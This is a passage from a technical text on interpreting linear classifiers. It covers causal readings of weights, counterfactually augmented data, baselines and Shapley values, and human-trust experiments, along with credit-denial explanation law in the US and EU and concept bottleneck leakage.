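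Intensive care is a mediator here, so the weight of −0.16 reasonably summarizes asthma's total effect under existing treatment. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths would want the model to include this pattern. Relying on the weight becomes dangerous when the classifier's predictions change the treatment that made it negative.

The doctors' review established that the asthma weight should not influence admissions. It didn't establish why patients with asthma survived more often, since none of the 46 attributes in the data records treatment. It also didn't provide a correct weight. Caruana and colleagues suggest changing the weight to zero or a positive number, but the size of a positive weight would have to come from outside the data. Their newer model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected the same explanation for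 both patterns and left them for further investigation. The 1990s project had missed these patterns because its rule-learning method produced no rules about them.

Caruana warns that deleting such attributes from the data doesn't solve the problem. If the analyst refits the model without asthma, a correlated attribute such as wheezing could take over part of its weight. Caruana advises keeping the attribute during fitting and editing its weight afterwards.

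### Predicting from effects

A classifier can also predict an outcome from its effects. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts which cancer patients will develop blood clots. Its developers' selection procedure kept only two of 20 candidate attributes, the site of the tumour and the concentration of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood after clotting has started. D-dimer helps predict clots because it is a sign of one, so removing it from a patient's blood would lower the predicted risk without removing the clot.

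Effects can have much larger weights than causes. If 90% of people with an infection have a fever, compared with 5% of everyone else, the odds ratio is 9 × 19 = 171 and fever has a weight of 5.14. A cause that doubles the odds of infection has a weight of only 0.69. A drug that brings down the fever reduces the score by 5.14 without curing the infection. A doctor would be right to expect fever to have the largest weight, but that is no reason to treat fever to prevent infection.

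Doctors can still act on the clot predictions by giving a blood thinner to patients at high risk. They expect this to help because of clinical trials of the drug. To find out how much chemotherapy raises the risk of clots, Arnold and colleagues would build a different model that includes age, sex, tumour site and tumour size as confounders and excludes the platelet count, because chemotherapy changes it. They also advise against ranking a prediction model's attributes by their contribution, since each weight depends on the rest of the model.

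### What brain researchers may infer

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions each of these two kinds of model supports. An *encoding model* predicts each measurement of brain activity from the experimental condition, so it tests whether that measurement is associated with the condition, ignoring the other measurements. A *decoding model* predicts the condition from all the measurements together, as a linear classifier does. A measurement is relevant for decoding if it improves the prediction when all the others are available.

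The conclusions also depend on whether the experimental condition is a stimulus, such as a sound, that comes before the brain activity, or a response, such as a movement, that comes after it. The table condenses the sixteen rules.

| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
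| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Provides context | Provides context |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

Decoding alone can't establish whether a stimulus affects a measurement. In stimulus → A → B, measurement B is an effect of the stimulus but adds nothing to the prediction once A is known. In stimulus → A ← B, B improves the prediction by accounting for some of the variation in A, even though the stimulus doesn't affect B. Weichwald and colleagues describe such a measurement as providing context, and suppressors belong in this group.

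They applied the rules to electrical recordings from 18 men told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms in some higher brain areas were relevant for encoding but not for decoding. They concluded that the instruction affected these areas only through other parts of the brain.

The hospital's model resembles the response column, since patients smoke or exercise before they have heart attacks. A nonzero weight is therefore inconclusive, even for an attribute that is also associated with heart attacks on its own. Symptoms come after a disease, which matches the order in the stimulus column, but that column's firm conclusions also require experimenters to assign the stimulus at random, and nobody assigns diseases at random.

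The rule that an unassociated attribute isn't a cause requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that effects never cancel exactly. If the direct effect of X in the mediator example were −0.4, X's total effect would be −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. X would be unassociated with Y, and the rule would wrongly imply that X was not a cause. The rules also assume that researchers can detect every dependence. Linear models detect only correlations, and uncorrelated measurements can still be dependent unless they are jointly normal.

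### Conditions for reading one weight causally

To interpret its smoking weight of 0.45 as the effect of smoking on heart attacks, the hospital needs the other attributes in its model to meet three requirements set by Arnold and colleagues. Together, those attributes must remove every spurious association between smoking and heart attacks, leave the whole causal association in place, and create no new spurious associations. The hospital's model omits income, so it probably leaves some spurious association in place. If smoking changes blood pressure or cholesterol, the model also removes part of the effect. The 0.45 is therefore at best a direct effect, and it is probably confounded.

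Watson and colleagues list further conditions, which the table applies to smoking.

| Condition | What it means for smoking |
|---|---|
| Exchangeability | Smokers and non-smokers who are alike in the model's other attributes would have had the same average risk if none of them had smoked |
| Positivity | Every combination of the other attributes could include both smokers and non-smokers |
| No interference | One patient's smoking doesn't affect another's risk, as it might if they were married |
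| Consistency | "Not smoking" means something definite, such as never having started |

The hospital can partly check positivity by counting patients. It can't test exchangeability with its own data, because that would require the confounders it didn't measure. Researchers often neglect consistency. Watson and colleagues cite a review that found 29 epidemiological studies of hypothetical interventions, only one of which clearly explained how to carry out the intervention. Even if all these conditions hold, a penalty or a badly fitting straight line can distort the weight.

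Experts usually have to supply the causal diagram. If the same cardiologists also predict the weights, their predictions and the causal interpretation depend on the same beliefs, so a match between the predicted and learned weights is less independent evidence for that interpretation than it looks. The cardiologists should draw their diagrams when they fill in their sheets.

### Separate models and different environments

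The most direct way to avoid the Table 2 fallacy is to fit a separate model for each exposure, with its own confounders and without its mediators. This also allows a partial check of the diagram. Green and Popham worried that parents' social position might confound the effect of income on health. In their data, people whose parents had manual jobs had 2.80 times the odds of a low income. Adjusting for the person's own education and occupation reduced this to 1.28, leaving little association between parents' jobs and income that could confound the effect.

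Another test compares weights between environments, such as hospitals or years. If a weight measures a causal effect that is the same everywhere, it should stay the same when the attributes become more or less common. The analyst fits the same model in each environment and divides the difference between the two weights by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If smoking had a weight of 0.45 in one hospital and 0.95 in another, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.20, the ratio would be 0.50/0.25 = 2, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The difference could come from confounding, or smoking might do more harm in the second hospital's population, perhaps because people there smoke more.

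Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, call an attribute *robust* if its relationship with the outcome stays the same across environments, and *spurious* if the relationship can change. Suppose a robust attribute and a spurious one each average 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Within each class, both have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other. Logistic regression gives both a weight of 2 and classifies 92% of cases correctly. In a second environment, the spurious attribute's averages are reversed. Refitting the model there would change that attribute's weight to −2 and leave the robust attribute's weight at 2. The original classifier is right only half the time in the second environment, whereas one that used only the robust attribute would be right 84% of the time in both.

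Stability alone doesn't show that an attribute is a cause. In Joshi and He's simplified model, the class causes both attributes, so even the robust one is an effect. Fever, for example, is a dependable sign of infection in every hospital, but it doesn't cause the infection. The negative weight for asthma would also be stable across hospitals if they all gave asthma patients the same intensive care.

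### Rewriting the data

When the attributes are words, researchers can change them directly. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, without unnecessary changes. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, on 1,707 original reviews, the rewritten versions, or both.

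| Training reviews | Correct on original reviews | Correct on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% |

The classifier trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the rewritten ones. It had given large weights to genre words such as "romantic" (positive) and "horror" (negative), which the workers had left unchanged. Suppose "horror" appears in 70 negative and 30 positive reviews. Rewriting all of them adds 30 negative and 70 positive reviews that still contain the word, so it appears in 100 of each and no longer predicts the verdict. The classifier trained on both sets also did better on other kinds of text than one trained on the same number of original reviews. On Yelp reviews, for example, it was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 81.8%.

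However, the workers decided which words mattered. If "horror" loses its weight after they have left it in both versions, the change reflects their judgement and isn't independent evidence that they were right. They also differed over what to change. When two workers rewrote the same review, both edited only about a quarter of the positions that either had edited.

Joshi and He showed that such partial editing can do harm. If workers reverse a verdict by changing "excellent" to "dreadful" but leave "moving" in place, "moving" appears equally often in positive and negative versions. Its weight then falls towards zero, as the weight of "horror" does, although "moving", unlike "horror", expresses an opinion. In their simplified linear model, the edited data gave worse results than unedited data if the edited attributes carried less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

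They found the same problem in a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. When trained on pairs that workers had edited only by inserting words, the model was right on 55% of the pairs edited by adding or removing a negation, compared with 69% when trained on the same number of unedited pairs. Training on more types of edit improved its accuracy on other data.

Later researchers generated the edits by computer. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), sentiment classifiers trained with machine-written edits did better than those trained with Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten reviews on most tests with other kinds of text. The classifiers trained with the human rewrites did better on test reviews that people had rewritten, possibly because those reviews resembled their training data.

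## Explaining one decision from the weights, and whether people can use the explanation

A classifier's weights are the same for everyone, but people usually ask about one decision, such as why a model puts a patient at high risk or why a lender refused a loan. With a linear classifier, anyone who has the weights and the person's details can work out an answer by hand. But the answer depends on what the person is compared with, and experiments suggest that people often can't use it well.

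### Contributions and baselines

For the 70-year-old smoker in the made-up illness example, weight times value was 2.8 for age and 0.9 for smoking, so age seems to matter three times as much. But the 2.8 compares the patient with a newborn baby, which is rarely the comparison a doctor wants. An analyst can measure contributions from any baseline:

contribution of attribute j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − baseline value of attribute j)

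Suppose the average age in the population is 65 and 20% of people smoke. Relative to these averages, age contributes 0.04 × (70 − 65) = 0.2 and smoking contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, so smoking now contributes more.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Contribution of age | Contribution of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both attributes | −4.00 | 2.80 | 0.90 |
| Population average | −1.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
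| Non-smoker aged 40 | −2.40 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Smoker aged 80 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0 |

Every row adds up to the patient's score of −0.3, so all four are equally faithful to the classifier. They explain different things, such as why the score is higher than average or why it is lower than an older smoker's. A list of contributions is therefore incomplete unless it states the baseline.

Zero is a poor default because what it represents depends on how the data are recorded. If the classifier used year of birth instead of age, a patient born in 1956 would get the same score in 2026 from an intercept of 77.04 and a weight of −0.04 per year. Measured from zero, year of birth would contribute −78.24. Measured from the average year of birth, 1961, it would contribute 0.2, as age does.

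Smoking's contribution of 0.72 is also the average contribution it would make if the analyst compared the patient with each member of the population in turn. The analyst can therefore interpret the figure without imagining a person who is 20% a smoker.

### Shapley values for a linear model

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP uses them to divide a prediction among the attributes. The calculation starts with the average score, reveals the person's attributes one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. An attribute's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order:

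φⱼ = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of attributes revealed before attribute j, and v is the expected score given the attributes revealed so far.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to calculate the expected score for linear models. The *interventional* version keeps the unrevealed attributes at their distribution in the population. The *observational* version gives them the distribution they have among people who share the revealed values. If the patient turns out to be 70, for example, the observational version uses the smoking rate among 70-year-olds.

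An attribute's interventional Shapley value in a linear model is always wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μⱼ is the attribute's average. This is the attribute's contribution measured from the population average. The observational version gives the same values when the attributes are independent, but not when they are correlated.

Chen and colleagues use a simulated model with the score x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, in which every attribute averages 0, and explain a case where all three equal 1. If the attributes are independent, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ instead have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of 1, revealing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₃ to 0.8. The expected score then rises by 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4, and revealing x₃ afterwards adds only 0.6. In the opposite order, x₃ adds 4.6 and x₂ adds 0.4. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 2.4 for x₂ and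 2.6 for x₃, which are almost equal because of the correlation.

An attribute with a weight of zero can get credit in the same way. Suppose the score is x₁, and x₂ is correlated with it at 0.8. When both equal 1, revealing x₂ first raises the expected score by 0.8, and revealing it second adds nothing. Its observational Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for x₁.

Chen and colleagues found this in data on 25,535 participants in an American health survey. They fitted a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body-mass index was not in the model, so its interventional value was zero. When they included body-mass index in the observational calculation, it received credit and the other attributes received less. An observational explanation therefore depends on which attributes the analyst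 lists, even if the classifier stays the same.

Crediting unused attributes can be useful when a lender leaves a protected attribute such as race out of its model but still uses attributes closely related to it. Observational values can reveal this, although Chen and colleagues point out that a simple table of correlations can too. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

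### True to the model or true to the data

Some researchers object that the observational version credits attributes the model ignores. Others object that the interventional version evaluates the model on impossible cases, because it combines one person's values with other people's. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated attributes, where many combinations have little or no training data near them. This objection is weaker for linear models, because the contribution wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) uses other people's values only through their average, so it is the same whether or not the combinations are realistic.

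Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model", so they suit an applicant who wants to know how a bank's classifier reached its decision. A scientist who wants to know which attributes carry information about the outcome is better served by observational values, which are "true to the data".

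They tested each purpose. For the first, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's attributes by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set up to ten attributes to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. No other ranking could have done better, because setting an attribute to its average removes exactly wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) from the score, which is the attribute's interventional Shapley value. The test shows which values describe the classifier, but not whether a real applicant could act on them. An applicant can't change their age, and paying off a debt might change several attributes at once.

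For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by average Shapley value. The observational ranking included more of the 40 genes at every point in the list. The lasso tends to keep one of several correlated genes, and the observational version gives some credit to the others. Fitting an elastic net also helped, because it already spreads weight across correlated genes.

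The observational version takes much more work because it needs an expected score for every subset of the attributes, or 256 for the hospital's eight attributes and more than a billion for 30. Chen and colleagues' method also assumes that the attributes are jointly normal, which can't be true of yes-or-no attributes such as smoking. The interventional version needs only one subtraction and one multiplication per attribute. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions a source of controversy.

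### From log-odds to probability

Contributions add up exactly in log-odds, but people think about risk in probabilities. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, who want to know what would happen if an attribute with a weight of ln 5, or about 1.61, increased by one unit. The increase multiplies the odds by 5 for both.

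| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds before | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Odds after | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Probability after | 0.357 | 0.625 |
| Change in probability | 0.257 | 0.375 |

If the threshold for high risk is 0.5, Bob crosses it and Alice doesn't. Neither could have seen this from the weight alone.

A feature's contribution to a probability also depends on the order in which the analyst adds the features. In the illness example, a person with average attributes has a probability of 0.228, and the 70-year-old smoker has a probability of 0.426. If age is added first, it contributes 3.7 percentage points and smoking contributes 16.1. If smoking is added first, it contributes 15.0 points and age contributes 4.8. A Shapley-style average of the two orders gives 4.3 points for age and 15.5 for smoking, but these figures can't be assumed to apply to another patient.

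Dervovic and colleagues tested whether specialists could manage the conversion. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, the bank JPMorgan, and analysed answers from 36. Participants saw the weights of two-attribute models, along with an input and the resulting probability, and had to predict how the probability would change when one attribute changed. For every logistic model, they also saw a version that worked directly in probabilities. Nobody told them what kind of model either one was.

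Participants usually got the direction right for both kinds of model, since they only had to look at the sign of the weight. The straight-line version had a small advantage, with a 95% interval of 3 to 16 percentage points. Participants estimated the size of the change by choosing among 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know". With the logistic models, "don't know" was the most common response and correct answers were the least common. With the straight-line versions, most answers were correct, and the advantage was between 23 and 50 points. Even so, fewer participants preferred the straight-line version than said neither kind was easier, and only one preferred the logistic models.

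The study is good evidence that people can read the signs of logistic weights but not their sizes. It is weaker evidence about experts who know the model is a logistic regression, because the participants had to work out the curve from a few training examples, while someone who knew the formula and had a calculator could have answered every question.

### Replacing the curve with a straight line

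The straight-line version is Dervovic and colleagues' proposed solution. It keeps the fitted weights but replaces the logistic function with

probability = 0.5 + score / 5.2, limited to between 0 and 1

They prove that this line is the closest fit to the logistic curve, in squared error, among functions made of three straight pieces. Dividing a weight by 5.2 gives the change in probability per unit, so a weight of ln 5 adds 0.31 for everyone whose probability stays between the limits. Dervovic and colleagues add this to the original probabilities and get 0.41 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. But the new formula also changes the starting probabilities, to 0.08 and 0.29, so the results would strictly be 0.39 and 0.60. As before, only Bob crosses the threshold.

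On public credit and bankruptcy data, the change hardly affected how well the models ranked people by risk. Ranking is usually measured by the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. That chance didn't fall measurably for logistic regression and fell by about 0.003 for more complex additive models. The predicted probabilities became slightly less accurate, and their average error rose by roughly 0.005.

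The main drawback is at the extremes, where the formula turns any probability below about 7% into 0 and any above about 93% into 1. On the LendingClub data, the straight-line versions of the more complex models gave about 80% of cases a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The method would be a bad choice for the hospital's heart-attack model. Only 8% of its patients had heart attacks, so many patients with a small but real risk would be told that they had none.

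A hospital can avoid this drawback by keeping the logistic model and having the software calculate the probability before and after a change. Bob would then see 0.25 and 0.625 without having to know what log-odds are.

### Whether seeing the weights improves decisions

Predicting a model's output is useful only if it helps people decide when to trust the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The researchers recorded their hypotheses before each experiment. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with the help of a linear regression, which predicts prices directly, so they didn't have to convert log-odds.

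In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw a model with two attributes (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw one with eight. Some saw the weights and others didn't. The models gave the same prices for nearly all the flats, and everyone saw all eight attributes of each flat, so the main difference was how the model was presented. Participants guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows the average results for ten ordinary flats, whose average price was about $1.2 million.

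| Presentation | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight attributes, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two attributes, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight attributes, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
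| No model | | | $331,000 |

People were clearly better at predicting the model's output when they saw two weights, but not when they saw eight. Seeing the weights did not make them follow the model more closely in either case, although they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its prices. Having a model reduced their errors by about $90,000, and seeing its weights made little difference.

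The researchers also included a flat that the model priced far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. Seeing the weights kept people closer to the model's price, although the bathroom weight could have helped them notice the error. Average estimates were $1.38 million and $1.48 million in the two groups that saw the weights, compared with $1.25 million and $1.36 million in the two that didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave similar results.

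The third experiment was an exception. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they saw the model, and then had a chance to revise them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

A value of 1 means the person adopted the model's price, and 0.5 means they chose a price halfway between their own and the model's. Showing the weights again made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model on ordinary flats. This time, showing them didn't make people worse at correcting the model's errors.

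Participants may have looked carefully at each flat because they made their own estimates first. The fourth experiment tested a more direct way of drawing attention to the unusual flats. All 800 participants had the two-attribute model and didn't have to guess the price it would predict. Half saw a warning when a flat was unusual. The table shows participants' average estimates for two flats that the model overpriced, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

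| Floor area | Weights shown, no warning | Weights hidden, no warning | Weights shown, warning | Weights hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price again, by about $110,000. With a warning, estimates fell in both groups and the remaining differences were not significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the flat itself. They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

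Despite these results, experts may still gain something from reading weights. The participants were members of the public, and the large errors came from a handful of flats, all with too many bathrooms. The researchers used the $350,000 weight to find flats that the model would overprice. An analyst with time to study the weights can find such a fault, even though someone judging one flat after another may miss it.

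The eight-attribute model also had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, because it counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants mistook this for an error and trusted the model less. If so, a correctly fitted weight with a surprising sign can mislead users as well as the experts who review a model.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

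American lenders have long had to explain decisions based on scores. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Under section 1002.9, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders therefore keep lists of standard reasons, often called *reason codes*, and choose the ones that apply.

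The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. Both find the attributes on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

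The two baselines can produce different reasons. In this invented example, an applicant has 85 points and needs 125.

| Attribute | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall from those who just passed | Shortfall from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 48 | 52 | 18 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
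| Income | 20 | 28 | 45 | 8 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 30 | 36 | 5 | 11 |

If the lender reports two reasons, the first method gives payment history and length of residence, while the second gives income and payment history. Each shortfall is a contribution with its sign reversed, measured from a different baseline. Comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to the applicant, because it shows where they fell short of approval.

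The commentary also requires the reasons to be faithful, even if they aren't plausible. A lender must disclose an attribute that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how it counted against the applicant. A letter can list "length of residence" without stating that it was too short, so it may give neither the sign nor the size of a contribution. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

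The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew two circulars on these duties in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The first, issued in 2022, was about lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify specific reasons. In the second, the CFPB said that lenders could not choose reasons from the regulation's sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate. The regulation and its commentary still require accurate reasons.

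The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One ends the *effects test*, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group. Putting weight on a proxy for race could be such a practice. Two organisations challenged the amendments in court in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

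Colorado will add its own duties from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). Seeing the data lets customers check the values that went into a score, but they would also need the weights and a baseline to calculate how much each value contributed.

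### Why a formula isn't enough in the European Union

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this means for a credit score. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

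Attributes with equal weights can contribute different amounts to a person's score, so the weights alone don't explain it. If two standardised attributes both have a weight of 0.5, someone who is average on one and two standard deviations below average on the other gets contributions of 0 and −1. To find out what had counted against her, CK would also have needed her attribute values and a baseline to compare them with.

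An expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended giving CK the data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor, among other things. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. A list of logistic regression weights would therefore probably not be enough, however faithful it was. The court didn't say whether a very short formula, such as five items on an index card, would count as complex.

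The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. If only attribute j changes, the change needed to reach the threshold is

(score at the threshold − current score) / wⱼ

In Dervovic and colleagues' example, Bob would reach the threshold of 0.5 with an increase of 0.68 units, and Alice with 1.37. Neither would have to convert log-odds. But some attributes can't change, and several combinations of changes may lead to the same result, so someone still has to choose which combinations to report. The calculation also describes only the classifier, so changing an attribute may alter a person's score without altering their real risk, as lowering a fever does for someone with an infection.

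A company can't avoid giving an explanation simply by calling its formula a trade secret. It must show the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judgment rules out an Austrian provision that denied access to such information as a general rule.

Some researchers doubt that the ruling will achieve much. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, describes several sceptical papers from 2026, including one by German researchers who argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. Contributions have the same limit, because they show how a classifier reached a score, not whether it was right. They can still show whether a mistake in the data mattered. If the refused loan applicant proved that the lender had recorded the wrong length of residence, and correcting it added 12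 points, the total would rise from 85 to 97 and the lender would still refuse.

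## Linear classifiers built on another model's outputs or fitted to its choices

Hospitals record a patient's age directly, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels, and doctors have no expectation about the weight of a pixel. Developers can use a neural network to convert the image into attributes that doctors recognise, and then fit a linear classifier to those attributes. The classifier's weights are as easy to read as a weight on age, but their meaning depends on what information the network encodes in each attribute.

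Researchers also fit linear models to the decisions of a doctor or a language model. The weights belong to the researchers' model, as ProPublica's did, and the doctor or language model may reach decisions quite differently.

### Concepts scored by a network

In a *concept bottleneck model*, a network gives each image a score for every item on a list of named concepts, such as bone spurs. A second part, often a linear layer, then calculates the prediction from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used this design to grade knee arthritis from 36,369 X-rays. According to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which repeated the task, doctors can use the same ten concepts to grade a knee.

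With several classes, the linear layer has one weight for each pair of class and concept. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) uses these weights to split each class's score into positive and negative contributions from the concepts. A doctor can compare the weights with a sheet of expectations, as with any linear classifier. If the network has scored a concept wrongly, the doctor can also correct that score and see how the prediction changes.

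For *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), a radiologist judged how strongly each of 11 findings goes with each of six conditions, marking 10 of the 66 pairs as strong, 11 as weak and 45 as unrelated. The model estimates how likely each condition is to produce each finding and infers the condition from the findings, so its link strengths aren't linear weights. It allows links only for the 21 pairs marked strong or weak, so its links are guaranteed to match the radiologist's judgment on the other 45. Prediction is the better test of the radiologist's knowledge. The model ranked a random patient with a condition above one without it 80% of the time, compared with 76% for a version that learned all 66 links freely.

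Concept scores match their names only if the model is trained to make them match. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built a bottleneck that assesses pain in sheep from the signs on a clinical scale, such as the position of the ears. When they stopped training the network on experts' labels for these signs, its accuracy on the signs fell from 0.801 to 0.109, but its agreement with the experts about pain didn't change. The classifier still used only the named scores, but those scores no longer measured the signs they were named after.

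Even the 0.801 should be interpreted carefully, because always choosing the most common state of each sign would have been right 86.9% of the time. The network found the rarer, pain-related states at 3.5 to 8.3 times their base rates, which is better evidence that it had learned the signs.

### A sensible weight on a misleading score

Concept scores can also mislead even when they are accurate. *Leakage* occurs when a score carries information about the outcome beyond the concept it is named after. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images. Its concepts include the grade of the tumour but not whether the cancer has spread, which also matters for treatment. The network may then encode signs of spread in the score for grade.

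In this example with invented figures, the four kinds of patient below are equally common, and patients need a drug if their tumour is high-grade or has spread. The linear layer calculates −2 + 10 × the grade score.

| Patient | Grade score | Layer's score | Probability of recommending the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low grade, no spread | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Low grade, spread | 0.4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| High grade, no spread | 0.6 | 4 | 0.98 |
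| High grade, spread | 1.0 | 8 | Over 0.99 |

The network grades every tumour correctly if scores above 0.5 count as high grade. The layer's only weight is positive, as an oncologist would expect. But the grade score is 0.6 for high grade plus 0.4 for spread, so the whole model calculates −2 + 6 × grade + 4 × spread. The oncologist has approved a weight for grade without seeing that it also applies to spread.

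Correcting a score is then dangerous. An oncologist who sees 0.4 for a tumour that is plainly low-grade might change it to 0. This would lower the probability of recommending the drug from 0.88 to 0.12, even though the change only confirms what the network had already predicted correctly.

### Predicting odd and even numbers from "is it a 4?"

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with deliberately uninformative concepts. They trained a network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer to both was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed no better than 50%.

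The first network had never been trained to tell odd digits from even ones, so nothing in its training pushed it to remove that information from its scores. The scores contained the information because each was a probability. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so small differences between scores near zero still reflect the digit's shape. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone separated odd from even with 86% accuracy.

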